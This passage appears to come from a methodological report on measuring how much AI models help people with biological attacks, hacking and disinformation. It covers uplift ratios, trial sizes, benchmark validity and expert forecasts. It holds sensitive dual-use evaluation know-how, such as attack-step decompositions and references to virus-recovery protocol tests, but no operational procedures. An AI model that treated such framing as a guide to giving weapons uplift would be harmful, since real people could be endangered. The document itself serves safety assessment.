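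| Tasks | Source | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, programming | METR | 50 to 200 minutes or more in early 2025 | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer visually | METR | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | METR | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Hacking | Peters | 6 minutes in June 2025 | About 5 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | About 3 hours in 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
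| Hacking | AISI | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 80% success | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The two levels for hacking, three hours and six minutes, differ by a factor of thirty. At a doubling time of five months, models would need about two years to improve that much, but the models in the two studies came out less than a year apart, so much of the gap must come from the choice of tasks and the test conditions. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. In the example above, the horizon at 80% success is about six minutes, a fifth of the horizon at 50%.

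The growth rates agree better. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, and its own estimate for hacking is 4.7 months. These rates would multiply the horizon by about 7.2 and 5.9 in a year. But three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months for hacking, or 2.8-fold growth a year, so its estimate for one domain changed by much more than the two domains now differ. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

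Software and hacking are also closely related. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR's own tasks include some from cybersecurity. Agreement between software and hacking results is therefore weak evidence about biology.

Even the growth rates become hard to compare further from software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. The chance of success fell only from 60% to about 53% when tasks were ten times as long. With METR's average slope for software, it would fall to 17%.

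Because of this difference in slope, the same gain in success rate implies different growth in time horizon. If a new model raises the success rate on some task from 60% to 65%, its time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.3 with the software slope and by a factor of six with the slope for job tasks. Because the job-task slope is so flat, Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. METR's own rule would exclude data with a slope this flat. In about half of the job families (groups of related occupations), longer tasks were not detectably harder, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between length and difficulty is "not portable" between families.

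Within software, too, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time for each new set of tasks before interpreting the horizons. If difficulty hardly rises with time, they suggest reporting the models' estimated abilities instead of horizons.

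Biology and disinformation would probably need that check most. METR lists a test about laboratory protocols among possible future experiments, but written questions leave out the laboratory work itself. A laboratory step can take all night because cells need time to grow, which doesn't make it any harder for a person or an AI. In propaganda, a slogan that took a minute to write may persuade more people than a report that took a week.

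### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict uplift itself. A trial with human participants can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Researchers would run trials on some models and use the results to fit a regression, a formula that estimates one quantity from several others. Written out with its constant, it is:

U = β₀ + β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

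U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and the β values come from the trials. Suppose β₀ is 1, each point on a biology exam adds 0.02, and each point on an instruction-following test adds 0.01. A new model that scores 60 on the exam and 80 on the test would have a predicted uplift of 1 + 1.2 + 0.8, or 3. The developer would run a new trial only as a spot check, or if the prediction passed a threshold.

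Vaccaro and colleagues expect the best predictors to differ between domains, because uplift depends on specialised skills as well as general reasoning. For biology they suggest graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably a model follows instructions. For hacking they suggest general programming tests and exercises in writing attacks or breaking into systems. They name no predictors for disinformation. Assessors could therefore use the same method in every domain, with different benchmarks and weights.

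Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the formula, and the results they list would not support a fit. Only three models have uplift ratios for reconstructing a virus, and a formula with a constant and two benchmarks would normally fit three results exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. The one hacking study they list gives no ratio. The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, while a later report gave the same model 1.5 on what Vaccaro and colleagues describe as the same task.

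More trials would help with both problems, but not with the tendency of all scores to rise together. If every past model had scored the same on a biology exam as on a programming test, a formula that adds 0.05 for each biology point would fit the trials exactly as well as one that adds 0.05 for each programming point. With a constant of 1, the first formula would predict an uplift of 4 for a new model that scores 60 in biology and 90 in programming, while the second would predict 5.5. The trials can't show which is right, so someone who understands the dangerous task has to choose the predictors. The alternative is to run trials on models with deliberately uneven skills, such as one trained heavily on programming and little on biology.

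### The part most likely to transfer

A common set of scales for describing tasks has the best chance of transferring across the three domains, since Zhou and colleagues' scales kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar tests. Each domain would still need some scales of its own, such as manual skill for biology and audience size for disinformation. Growth rates might transfer between closely related fields such as software and hacking, if longer tasks get harder at about the same rate in both.

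The numerical weights are much less likely to transfer, because the effect of difficulty reversed between two laboratory games. Researchers could test them by fitting a formula to two domains and predicting uplift in the third, using harmless laboratory work for biology. The formula should at least predict uplift there more accurately than the average from the other two domains does. The 1984 typology failed the equivalent test even within a single kind of research.

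## The uplift ratio as a common unit

A formula fitted to two domains can predict uplift in a third only if uplift means the same thing in all three. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure it with the uplift ratio, U:

U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

If volunteers average 20 points with a web browser and 50 points with the browser and a model, U is 2.5. A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U below 1 means people did worse with it.

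Vaccaro and colleagues favor the ratio partly because it is easy to read. An official who has never studied statistics can understand "five times as well". They also argue that U has no units, so researchers can use it to compare trials that measure accuracy, items completed per minute or an expert's rating of quality. A universal metric depends on that comparability, but the argument for it is much weaker than the argument for readability.

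### People, the AI, and both together

Two groups are enough to calculate U, but Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The extra group allows a synergy ratio, S:

S = performance together ÷ the better of people alone and the AI alone

Suppose people score 20 alone, the AI scores 50 alone, and together they score 60. U is 3 and S is 1.2. If the AI scores 80 alone, U is still 3, but S falls to 0.75 because working with people lowers the AI's score. A developer who left out the AI-alone group would miss that the AI is more dangerous without a user.

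Something like this may have happened in hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the British government in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. But it also reports that the AI agents available in April 2026 made offensive hacking much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. Newer models probably account for part of the change, since the trial ended in January. Still, anyone who relied on the trial's U would have underestimated the danger within months.

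AI doesn't always do better alone. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people tested the security of a network, half of them with an AI coding assistant. Working alone with the same budget, the assistant failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

In a test described in Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists using the model averaged 4.3 failures, and five runs of the model alone averaged 4.0. The biologists don't seem to have added much, although five runs is a small sample. For hands-on laboratory work, a language model alone scores zero, so S equals U.

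### Scores without a true zero

A ratio of scores makes sense only if a score of zero means none of the thing measured. If a model raises the average score from 10 to 20, U is 2. Adding 50 points to every score would lower U to 1.17 without changing anyone's ability.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. If scores rise from 30% to 40%, U is 1.33. The usual correction for guessing rescales the scores so that 25% becomes zero, which changes them to 6.7% and 20% and raises U to 3.

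Marking schemes can have a large effect in practice too. The two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning to acquire a biological weapon, 2.1 and 1.5, came from different versions of the scheme. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models, the lower figure came from an updated rubric by the consultancy Deloitte. The update removed about half of the apparent gain over a U of 1.

Even with a true zero, a ratio of scores isn't meaningful if the points are arbitrary. *Beyond Automation* awards 5 points for a high-severity security flaw and 1 point for an informative finding, so a person who finds one high-severity flaw ties with a person who finds five informative findings. If the flaw were worth 10 points, the first person would have scored twice as high as the second.

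Attitude scales have no natural zero, but changes in attitude do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), readers rated political propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph, and one of their five paragraphs was about an unrelated subject such as coral reefs. Researchers can subtract the change after the unrelated paragraph from the change after a persuasive one. The ratio of the AI-assisted result to the human one is legitimate but can be very unstable. If human writing moves readers by 0.5 points and AI-assisted writing moves them by 1.5, U is 3, although the AI contributed only one point out of 100.

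### How the baseline changes the ranking

Success rates do have a true zero, and U can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose Model A raises the success rate on one task from 5% to 20%, and Model B raises it on another from 50% to 90%:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 4 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio | 4.75 | 9 |
| Difference in success rate | 15 points | 40 points |
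| Extra successes per thousand attempts | 150 | 400 |
| Failure rate without AI ÷ failure rate with AI | 1.2 | 5 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of success with the AI by the odds without it. A 20% success rate gives odds of 0.25 (one success for every four failures), and a 5% rate gives odds of about 0.053. Model A looks more dangerous by the uplift ratio and less dangerous by every other measure in the table.

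In the last row, U depends on whether we count successes or failures, even though both describe the same results. In the virus-protocol trial, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model's users did 1.5 times as well if we count failures, but 1.2 times as well if we count the checks they passed (13.7 against 11.4). The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping success and failure only inverts it.

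A high baseline also limits how large U can be. In its threat analysis for Claude 4, Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a U of only 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, that threshold was also impossible to reach, since it required a score of 105%. In practice, only the company's lower limit of 2.8 could affect the decision. Claude Opus 4 users averaged 63%, or a U of 2.5, and Anthropic judged this close enough to the limit to add stronger safeguards as a precaution.

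Anthropic had seen a more extreme version of this in a 2024 laboratory pilot. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift among eight participants, but the group with only internet access did surprisingly well on every task. If a control group already completes 90% of the work, U can't exceed 1.11.

The baseline also depends on whether the control group follows the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in the control group may use commercial AI tools at home after a session. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 40% succeed with it, so U is 4. If a quarter of the control group secretly use the model, the group's success rate rises to 17.5% and U drops to 2.3.

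### Infinite uplift

If nobody in the control group succeeds, calculating U requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", which should bring the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is someone who knows nothing about gene synthesis and asks a model for instructions to make poliovirus from mail-order DNA.

A model that makes an impossible task possible is more worrying than one that speeds up a task people can already do. But a small control group can score zero by chance, even if the task is possible without AI. If 5% of people could succeed without AI, a control group of ten would all fail about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). With five people per group, as in the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the chance is 77%. The control group would need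 59 people to bring that chance below 5%.

If three of ten people succeed with the model and none of ten succeed without it, U is infinite. But even if the model made no difference and the same three people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put all three in the model group about one time in ten.

The flag also treats a model that helps one person in ten succeed the same as a model that helps all ten. Infinity cannot be used in the formula Vaccaro and colleagues propose for forecasting uplift. A common statistical fix adds half a success and half a failure to each group, which gives a U of 7 for three successes against none. Adding a tenth of each instead gives 31, so the result depends mostly on the amount added. It would be better to report the counts, three out of ten and none out of ten, with a range for the difference.

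### How many people a trial needs

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to have 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a U of 5. This means that a trial would have a 95% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model's uplift were that large. They use the conventional 5% significance threshold, so a model with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials.

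If *p* is the success rate without the AI and *q* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 13 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The 13 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The same U can require very different numbers of people:

| Success rate without AI | People per group to detect U = 5 | People per group to detect U = 2 |
|---|---|---|
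| 1% | 470 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 77 | 715 |
| 10% | 28 | 325 |

If the model raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, a trial with ten people in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in twenty, using a standard exact test. Detailed marking helps, because a score out of 100 carries more information than a pass or fail. This is why Anthropic could find a clear difference between scores of 25% and 63% with groups of eight to ten people.

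A trial designed to detect an uplift ratio (U) of 5 suits rare attacks by novices better than it suits fraud, where a 10% increase in success could be very costly. If the baseline success rate is 5%, a trial with 77 people per group would detect a doubling of that rate only about 22% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how strict the significance test should be. Vaccaro and colleagues favour leniency because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They object to relying on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, because it can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% threshold for new claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Meeting that threshold with the same statistical power requires about 50% more participants.

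Both positions have a drawback. A trial that measures 20 independent outcomes without any correction has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the model has no effect. That risk is probably acceptable to a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, but not to a scientist claiming to have discovered an effect. Both papers recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would let readers apply their own standard.

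Vaccaro and colleagues are stricter about claims of safety. They want developers to use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out uplift above a limit set in advance. A finding of "no significant difference" in a trial of 15 teams still leaves a wide range of uplift possible.

### What the published trials found

Most safety tests can't produce a U at all. In a list of 18 public sources on biology evaluations up to 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, marks only six as involving a controlled study. The nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues collected do compare people with and without an AI, but four of them come without a ratio:

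| Run by | Task | People | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Not listed | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 8 to 10 per group | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (3.7 Sonnet) |
| Anthropic | Reconstruct a virus | Not listed | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (3.7 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI | Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 100 | 1.15 |
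| RAND | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |
| Anthropic | Answer questions relevant to weapons | 30 | None given |
| Anthropic | Acquire an infectious virus | 24 | None given |
| Meta | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Not listed | None given |
| Meta | Complete a hacking challenge | 62 | None given |

AI developers ran eight of the nine. Vaccaro and colleagues mark only two of the ratios as statistically significant, and one of those is the 2.1 that became 1.5 under the new marking scheme. None of the ratios comes close to 5. All of them concern biology, so they can't support a comparison between domains.

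The NeuroGrid hacking contest, described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, gives a ratio for cybersecurity. About 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI teams may simply have been more skilled or motivated. The closest equivalent for disinformation is an experiment in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that compared AI-written propaganda with real covert propaganda.

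| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* | 57 novices answering biology questions | U = 4.16 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices completing laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; U = 0.79 |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | 527 participants planning four kinds of attack | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
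| Sperisen and colleagues | 157 people attempting hacking challenges | No significant uplift |
| Help Net Security | 1,078 teams in a hacking contest | U = 1.6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8,221 people in a propaganda experiment | 21.2 points for AI, 23 for human propaganda; ratio 0.92 |

The ratios do not show that AI helps biologists most and propagandists least. The highest and lowest ratios both come from biology, and the 0.79 is based on about four successes against five. The propaganda experiment compared a model with professionals, while the biology trials compared novices with and without help. A novice propagandist might gain a great deal. In NeuroGrid, too, the advantage of AI was largest among the lower-ranked teams.

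### Choosing a measure for each domain

The effect of a gain on one task depends on how tasks combine into an attack. In the opening example, doubling the success rate on each step or attempt from 20% to 40% made a ten-step biological plot about a thousand times more likely to succeed but barely helped a hacker with twenty attempts.

Ratios work best in the biological case, because the ratios for successive steps multiply. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a way to collect suitable data. Its expert graders estimated the chance of success at each stage of an attack plan, assuming every earlier stage had worked. These estimates are opinions rather than measured results, but they have a true zero and can be multiplied across stages.

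The same study tests for "material" uplift using differences, which suit this purpose less well than ratios. A gain has to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. A rise from 3% to 12% at one stage would be too small to count, even though it quadruples the whole plan's chance of success, while a rise from 50% to 60% would be large enough despite multiplying that chance by only 1.2.

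Hacking is different because there are so many attempts. A more useful measure is the expected number of extra successes:

extra successes = (attempts with AI × success rate with AI) − (attempts without AI × success rate without AI)

Suppose criminals make 100,000 break-in attempts a year and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 1.1%. The uplift ratio U is only 1.1, but there are 100 extra break-ins. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, there are 1,200 extra break-ins and U is still 1.1. Now suppose one group a year attempts a biological attack and AI raises its chance of success from 1% to 4%. U is 4, but the expected increase is 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. The biological threat could still be the greater danger if an attack killed enough people, so comparing domains also requires an estimate of the harm from each success.

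Time saved is another good measure for hacking, where attackers race against the people repairing software. Time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one group was five times as fast as another. But averaging only the times of people who finish can mislead. If the two best hackers in a control group of ten finish in three hours and the other eight give up, while eight out of ten people with AI finish in an average of five hours, the AI will seem to slow people down. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the share of each group that has finished by each hour.

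For disinformation, the most sensible measure to start with is the difference in points, because attitude scales have no true zero. Multiplying that difference by the number of people reached gives a rough total effect. A message that moves a thousand people by three points does less than one that moves a million people by one point, even though its effect per person is three times as large.

| Measure | Where it works best | Main weakness |
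|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | Steps in a biological attack, given real success rates | Unstable near zero, capped at high baselines |
| Odds ratio | Comparing models on pass-or-fail tests of varying difficulty, such as hacking challenges | Easily mistaken for a ratio of probabilities |
| Difference | Persuasion experiments | Makes large relative gains on rare successes look small |
| Time saved | Hacking tasks that most people can finish | Misleading if many people never finish |
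| Expected extra successes | Common attacks such as fraud and hacking | Needs the number of attempts, which is very uncertain in biology |

Developers can report more than one measure. Vaccaro and colleagues already ask them to publish the scores for people alone, the AI alone and both together, as well as the ratio. For pass-or-fail tasks, if developers also reported how many people were in each group and how many succeeded, readers could calculate the difference, the odds ratio or U themselves.

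## Calibration in biosecurity

Evaluators would ideally calibrate a biological metric by comparing AI models' scores with the attacks that people later carried out using those models, but there are far too few attacks to do this. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models, ranks the types of evidence. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by benchmarks and other tests on a computer, then trials in which people do laboratory work with and without AI. Attacks that involved AI would rank highest, but even they might be inconclusive. SecureBio expects the first such attackers to be people who could almost manage without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that the model made the difference.

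Evaluators can check benchmark scores against laboratory trials, though these are expensive. They rely mostly on expert opinion to judge what the trial results imply about real attacks.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps novices with biology. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* describes a trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult problems at a computer. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about a 3.5-fold increase.

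*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with LLMs and 6.6% of those without completed the three core tasks. Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that used partial pooling to combine results from all five tasks. It estimated that people with LLMs were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

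*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is a reasonable guess, but the trials differ in too many other ways to test it.

The computer and laboratory trials measured different outcomes. Participants in the computer trial lost credit only for the answers they got wrong, whereas those in the laboratory failed the whole workflow if they failed any of its three core tasks. The pooled estimate is a fairer comparison because it concerns single tasks. The volunteers also differed. About four in five laboratory volunteers were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, while some volunteers in the computer trial had experience testing AI models. The laboratory volunteers had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, while the longest computer tasks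 allowed 13 hours.

The results are also closer than the published intervals suggest. The laboratory interval ends at 2.62 and the computer interval starts at 2.63, but the computer interval is for an odds ratio. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, it corresponds to an uplift ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3, which overlaps slightly with the laboratory interval. The laboratory trial was also less informative than its size implies. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With the success rates they observed, they had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

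Uplift can disappear even in tasks that involve no physical work. In one of the eight computer task sets, a long virology design problem, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that the problem was based on. They suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, because nobody had to find the paper.

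Conversely, some of the failures in the laboratory began with choices participants made at a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined chat transcripts and notebooks from the trial. Before one of the core tasks, which involved assembling DNA, participants had to choose a suitable method and the right materials from a list. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method.

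Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% in the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues can't know whether the other 31 would have failed even with a workable plan, but bad advice from the models clearly caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill.

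In a cleaner test, researchers would randomly assign novices from one group to a written or a physical version of the same project, with or without a model. If the model helped more with the written version, the difference could not be due to the people or the subject.

### Whether the similarity index could separate the tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues' 18-feature index probably wouldn't show evaluators that a computer task and a laboratory task may give different results. The index has no feature for manual skill, so the difference would have to show up in features such as time, tools and materials.

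Suppose the computer task has the same ratings as the proxy task in the worked example, and the laboratory task differs only in time horizon, tools and materials, which are each rated 0.9 instead of 0.4 or 0.5. With equal weights, the cosine similarity between the two tasks is 0.96, higher than the 0.90 between the example's proxy and target, which are both written tasks. On the illustrative curve, the computer task would have a 91% chance of being a valid proxy for the laboratory task.

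The two trials can't show whether this 91% is right, because that depends on how uplift varies from model to model. Participants in both trials could switch between several models, so each trial produced only one overall result for the mixture.

Trials with a separate group for each model would be more useful. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial writes, in lessons published by METR (2026), that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Separate groups would still need more volunteers, and this trial was already too small for its main comparison.

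### What written benchmarks cover

Benchmarks are easier to repeat than trials, and developers rely on them heavily. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The three most common benchmarks vary in how close they come to laboratory work.

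The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz. LAB-Bench tests skills useful to a research assistant, such as interpreting figures. In one part, the model must find an error that the test's designers inserted into a published protocol, but a real attacker could download the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test is more realistic because its questions are requests for help with practical problems in virology, and its designers chose questions whose answers aren't on the internet.

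Even the most realistic of these tests left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Expert virologists average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the computer trial, novices scored 28% on it with models and 5% without. Yet similar models produced no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the laboratory workflow. Ho and Berg say developers' tests have two major gaps, physical skill and access to equipment and facilities. They think sceptics might be overstating the importance of physical skill, but say only laboratory studies could settle the question.

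SecureBio still considers ruling out danger an important use of benchmarks, since a low score is reassuring if the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. But models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, and a high score is much harder to interpret. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out that possibility.

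OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older benchmarks often used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than the results people get in a laboratory. A model that interprets ambiguous results well could help a novice work out what went wrong in an experiment, but the novice would still have to repeat it.

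Benchmarks are cheaper than trials mainly because they can be reused. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a large uplift trial costs millions. METR's figures are closer together, at $1.9 million for the laboratory trial and, among benchmarks, $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers can run an existing benchmark on a new model for a fraction of the original cost, whereas the trial occupied a team of four for over a year.

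### Adding the attacker and the rest of the plot

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on the tasks involved in an attack. A longer list of biology questions wouldn't tell evaluators who could use the answers. Ten specialists helped divide a bacterial attack into nine categories and 27 elements, then identified 117 tasks that an attacker might need to carry out. Other participants wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The researchers published the categories but restricted the full list of tasks to vetted users, because it could help someone plan an attack.

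They accounted for the attacker's skill partly by choosing question writers with different levels of expertise. Seven were experts and eight had little or no technical background in biology, since a beginner asks different things from a trained scientist. A small extremist group might need help obtaining any harmful agent, while a state programme might already have one and need help producing it on a large scale. The same answer could give the extremist group a great deal of uplift and the state programme none.

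The framework also covers operational steps, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police. The researchers kept 1,361 of the original 2,991 questions after removing duplicates, questions about terrorism in general and questions that were easy to answer without AI. Only 28% of these concern producing the agent or turning it into a weapon. The rest cover decisions, acquisition, delivery and other parts of the plot that would not be on a biology exam.

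Grouping benchmark questions by task can change how dangerous a model appears. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that answers only 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but whose correct answers form a fairly complete guide to one weapons-related task. Its average score would understate the danger.

The number of questions in a category doesn't measure its importance. Avoiding discovery accounts for 7% of the questions, but it might be where most plots fail. An evaluator who averaged all the answers would weight each category by its number of questions, which nobody chose for that purpose. The framework also covers only bacteria so far, so evaluators would need to check its list of tasks before using it for viruses.

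### Judgement in place of attack data

Historical weapons programmes and failed plots provide some evidence about which steps stop attackers. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has ever planned a biological attack. Designers therefore depend on past cases and deduction. The cases are a skewed sample, because groups that gave up quietly may never have been noticed. They also mostly predate useful language models, so a historian may be able to establish that a group got stuck on production, but not whether a chatbot would have got it past that step.

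Expert elicitation, the systematic collection of expert estimates, can address AI directly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial before the results were in. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. This was a rare chance to check such estimates against an outcome:

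| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' guesses were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The trial suggests that a metric's baseline should be measured where possible, not taken from specialists' guesses. The samples were small, though, and one trial doesn't show that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk.

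The same people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. They also said how that estimate would change if a later trial found higher success rates with models. The median was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A simple line fits these answers quite well:

outbreak risk (%) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × novices who succeed with a model (%)

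This is a crude version of the calibration curve a biological metric needs, and it shows why a fivefold uplift doesn't increase the danger fivefold. One reading is that about 0.2 percentage points of the risk are unrelated to novices' abilities. The definition includes laboratory accidents, for example, which would happen whether or not novices got better at biology. If only the remaining 0.1 points grow fivefold, the total rises from 0.3% to 0.7%.

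The curve is much less certain than the formula suggests. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate to 0.2% and agreed more closely. Their closer agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, and no plausible number of years without an outbreak could distinguish a yearly risk of 0.2% from one of 0.3%.

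### Why the bottleneck matters

In a stepwise model, analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each and combine the estimates, rather than guessing the overall chance directly. The result depends as much on how they combine the estimates as on the estimates themselves.

Take a project with only two steps, planning and laboratory work. Of 1,000 people, 200 can make a workable plan and ten can do the laboratory work. Now suppose that one model raises the number who can plan to 800, while another raises the number who can do the laboratory work to 40. Each has quadrupled success at one step. The effect on the whole project depends on whether the two skills go together:

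| | Can plan | Can do the laboratory work | Finish, if the skills are unrelated | Finish, if everyone with the rarer skill also has the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Model that helps with planning | 800 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Model that helps with laboratory work | 200 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Both kinds of help | 800 | 40 | 32 | 40 |

If the skills are unrelated, the probability of having both is the product of the probabilities of having each. Either model then quadruples the number who finish, from two to eight, although better planning could never bring the total above ten. If everyone who can do the laboratory work can already plan, better planning adds nobody. This second assumption is often more realistic, because people who are good at difficult laboratory work usually know how to plan it. Multiplying the uplift ratios for separate steps can therefore greatly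 overstate the uplift for the whole plot.

The laboratory trial had a bottleneck of this kind. Of the 77 people in the model group, 53 grew cells, 12 assembled DNA and four completed all three core tasks. Even if a better model had enabled all 77 to grow cells, no more than 12 could have completed all three. Scores on a benchmark mainly about growing cells could have risen sharply while the number of people who completed every task hardly changed.

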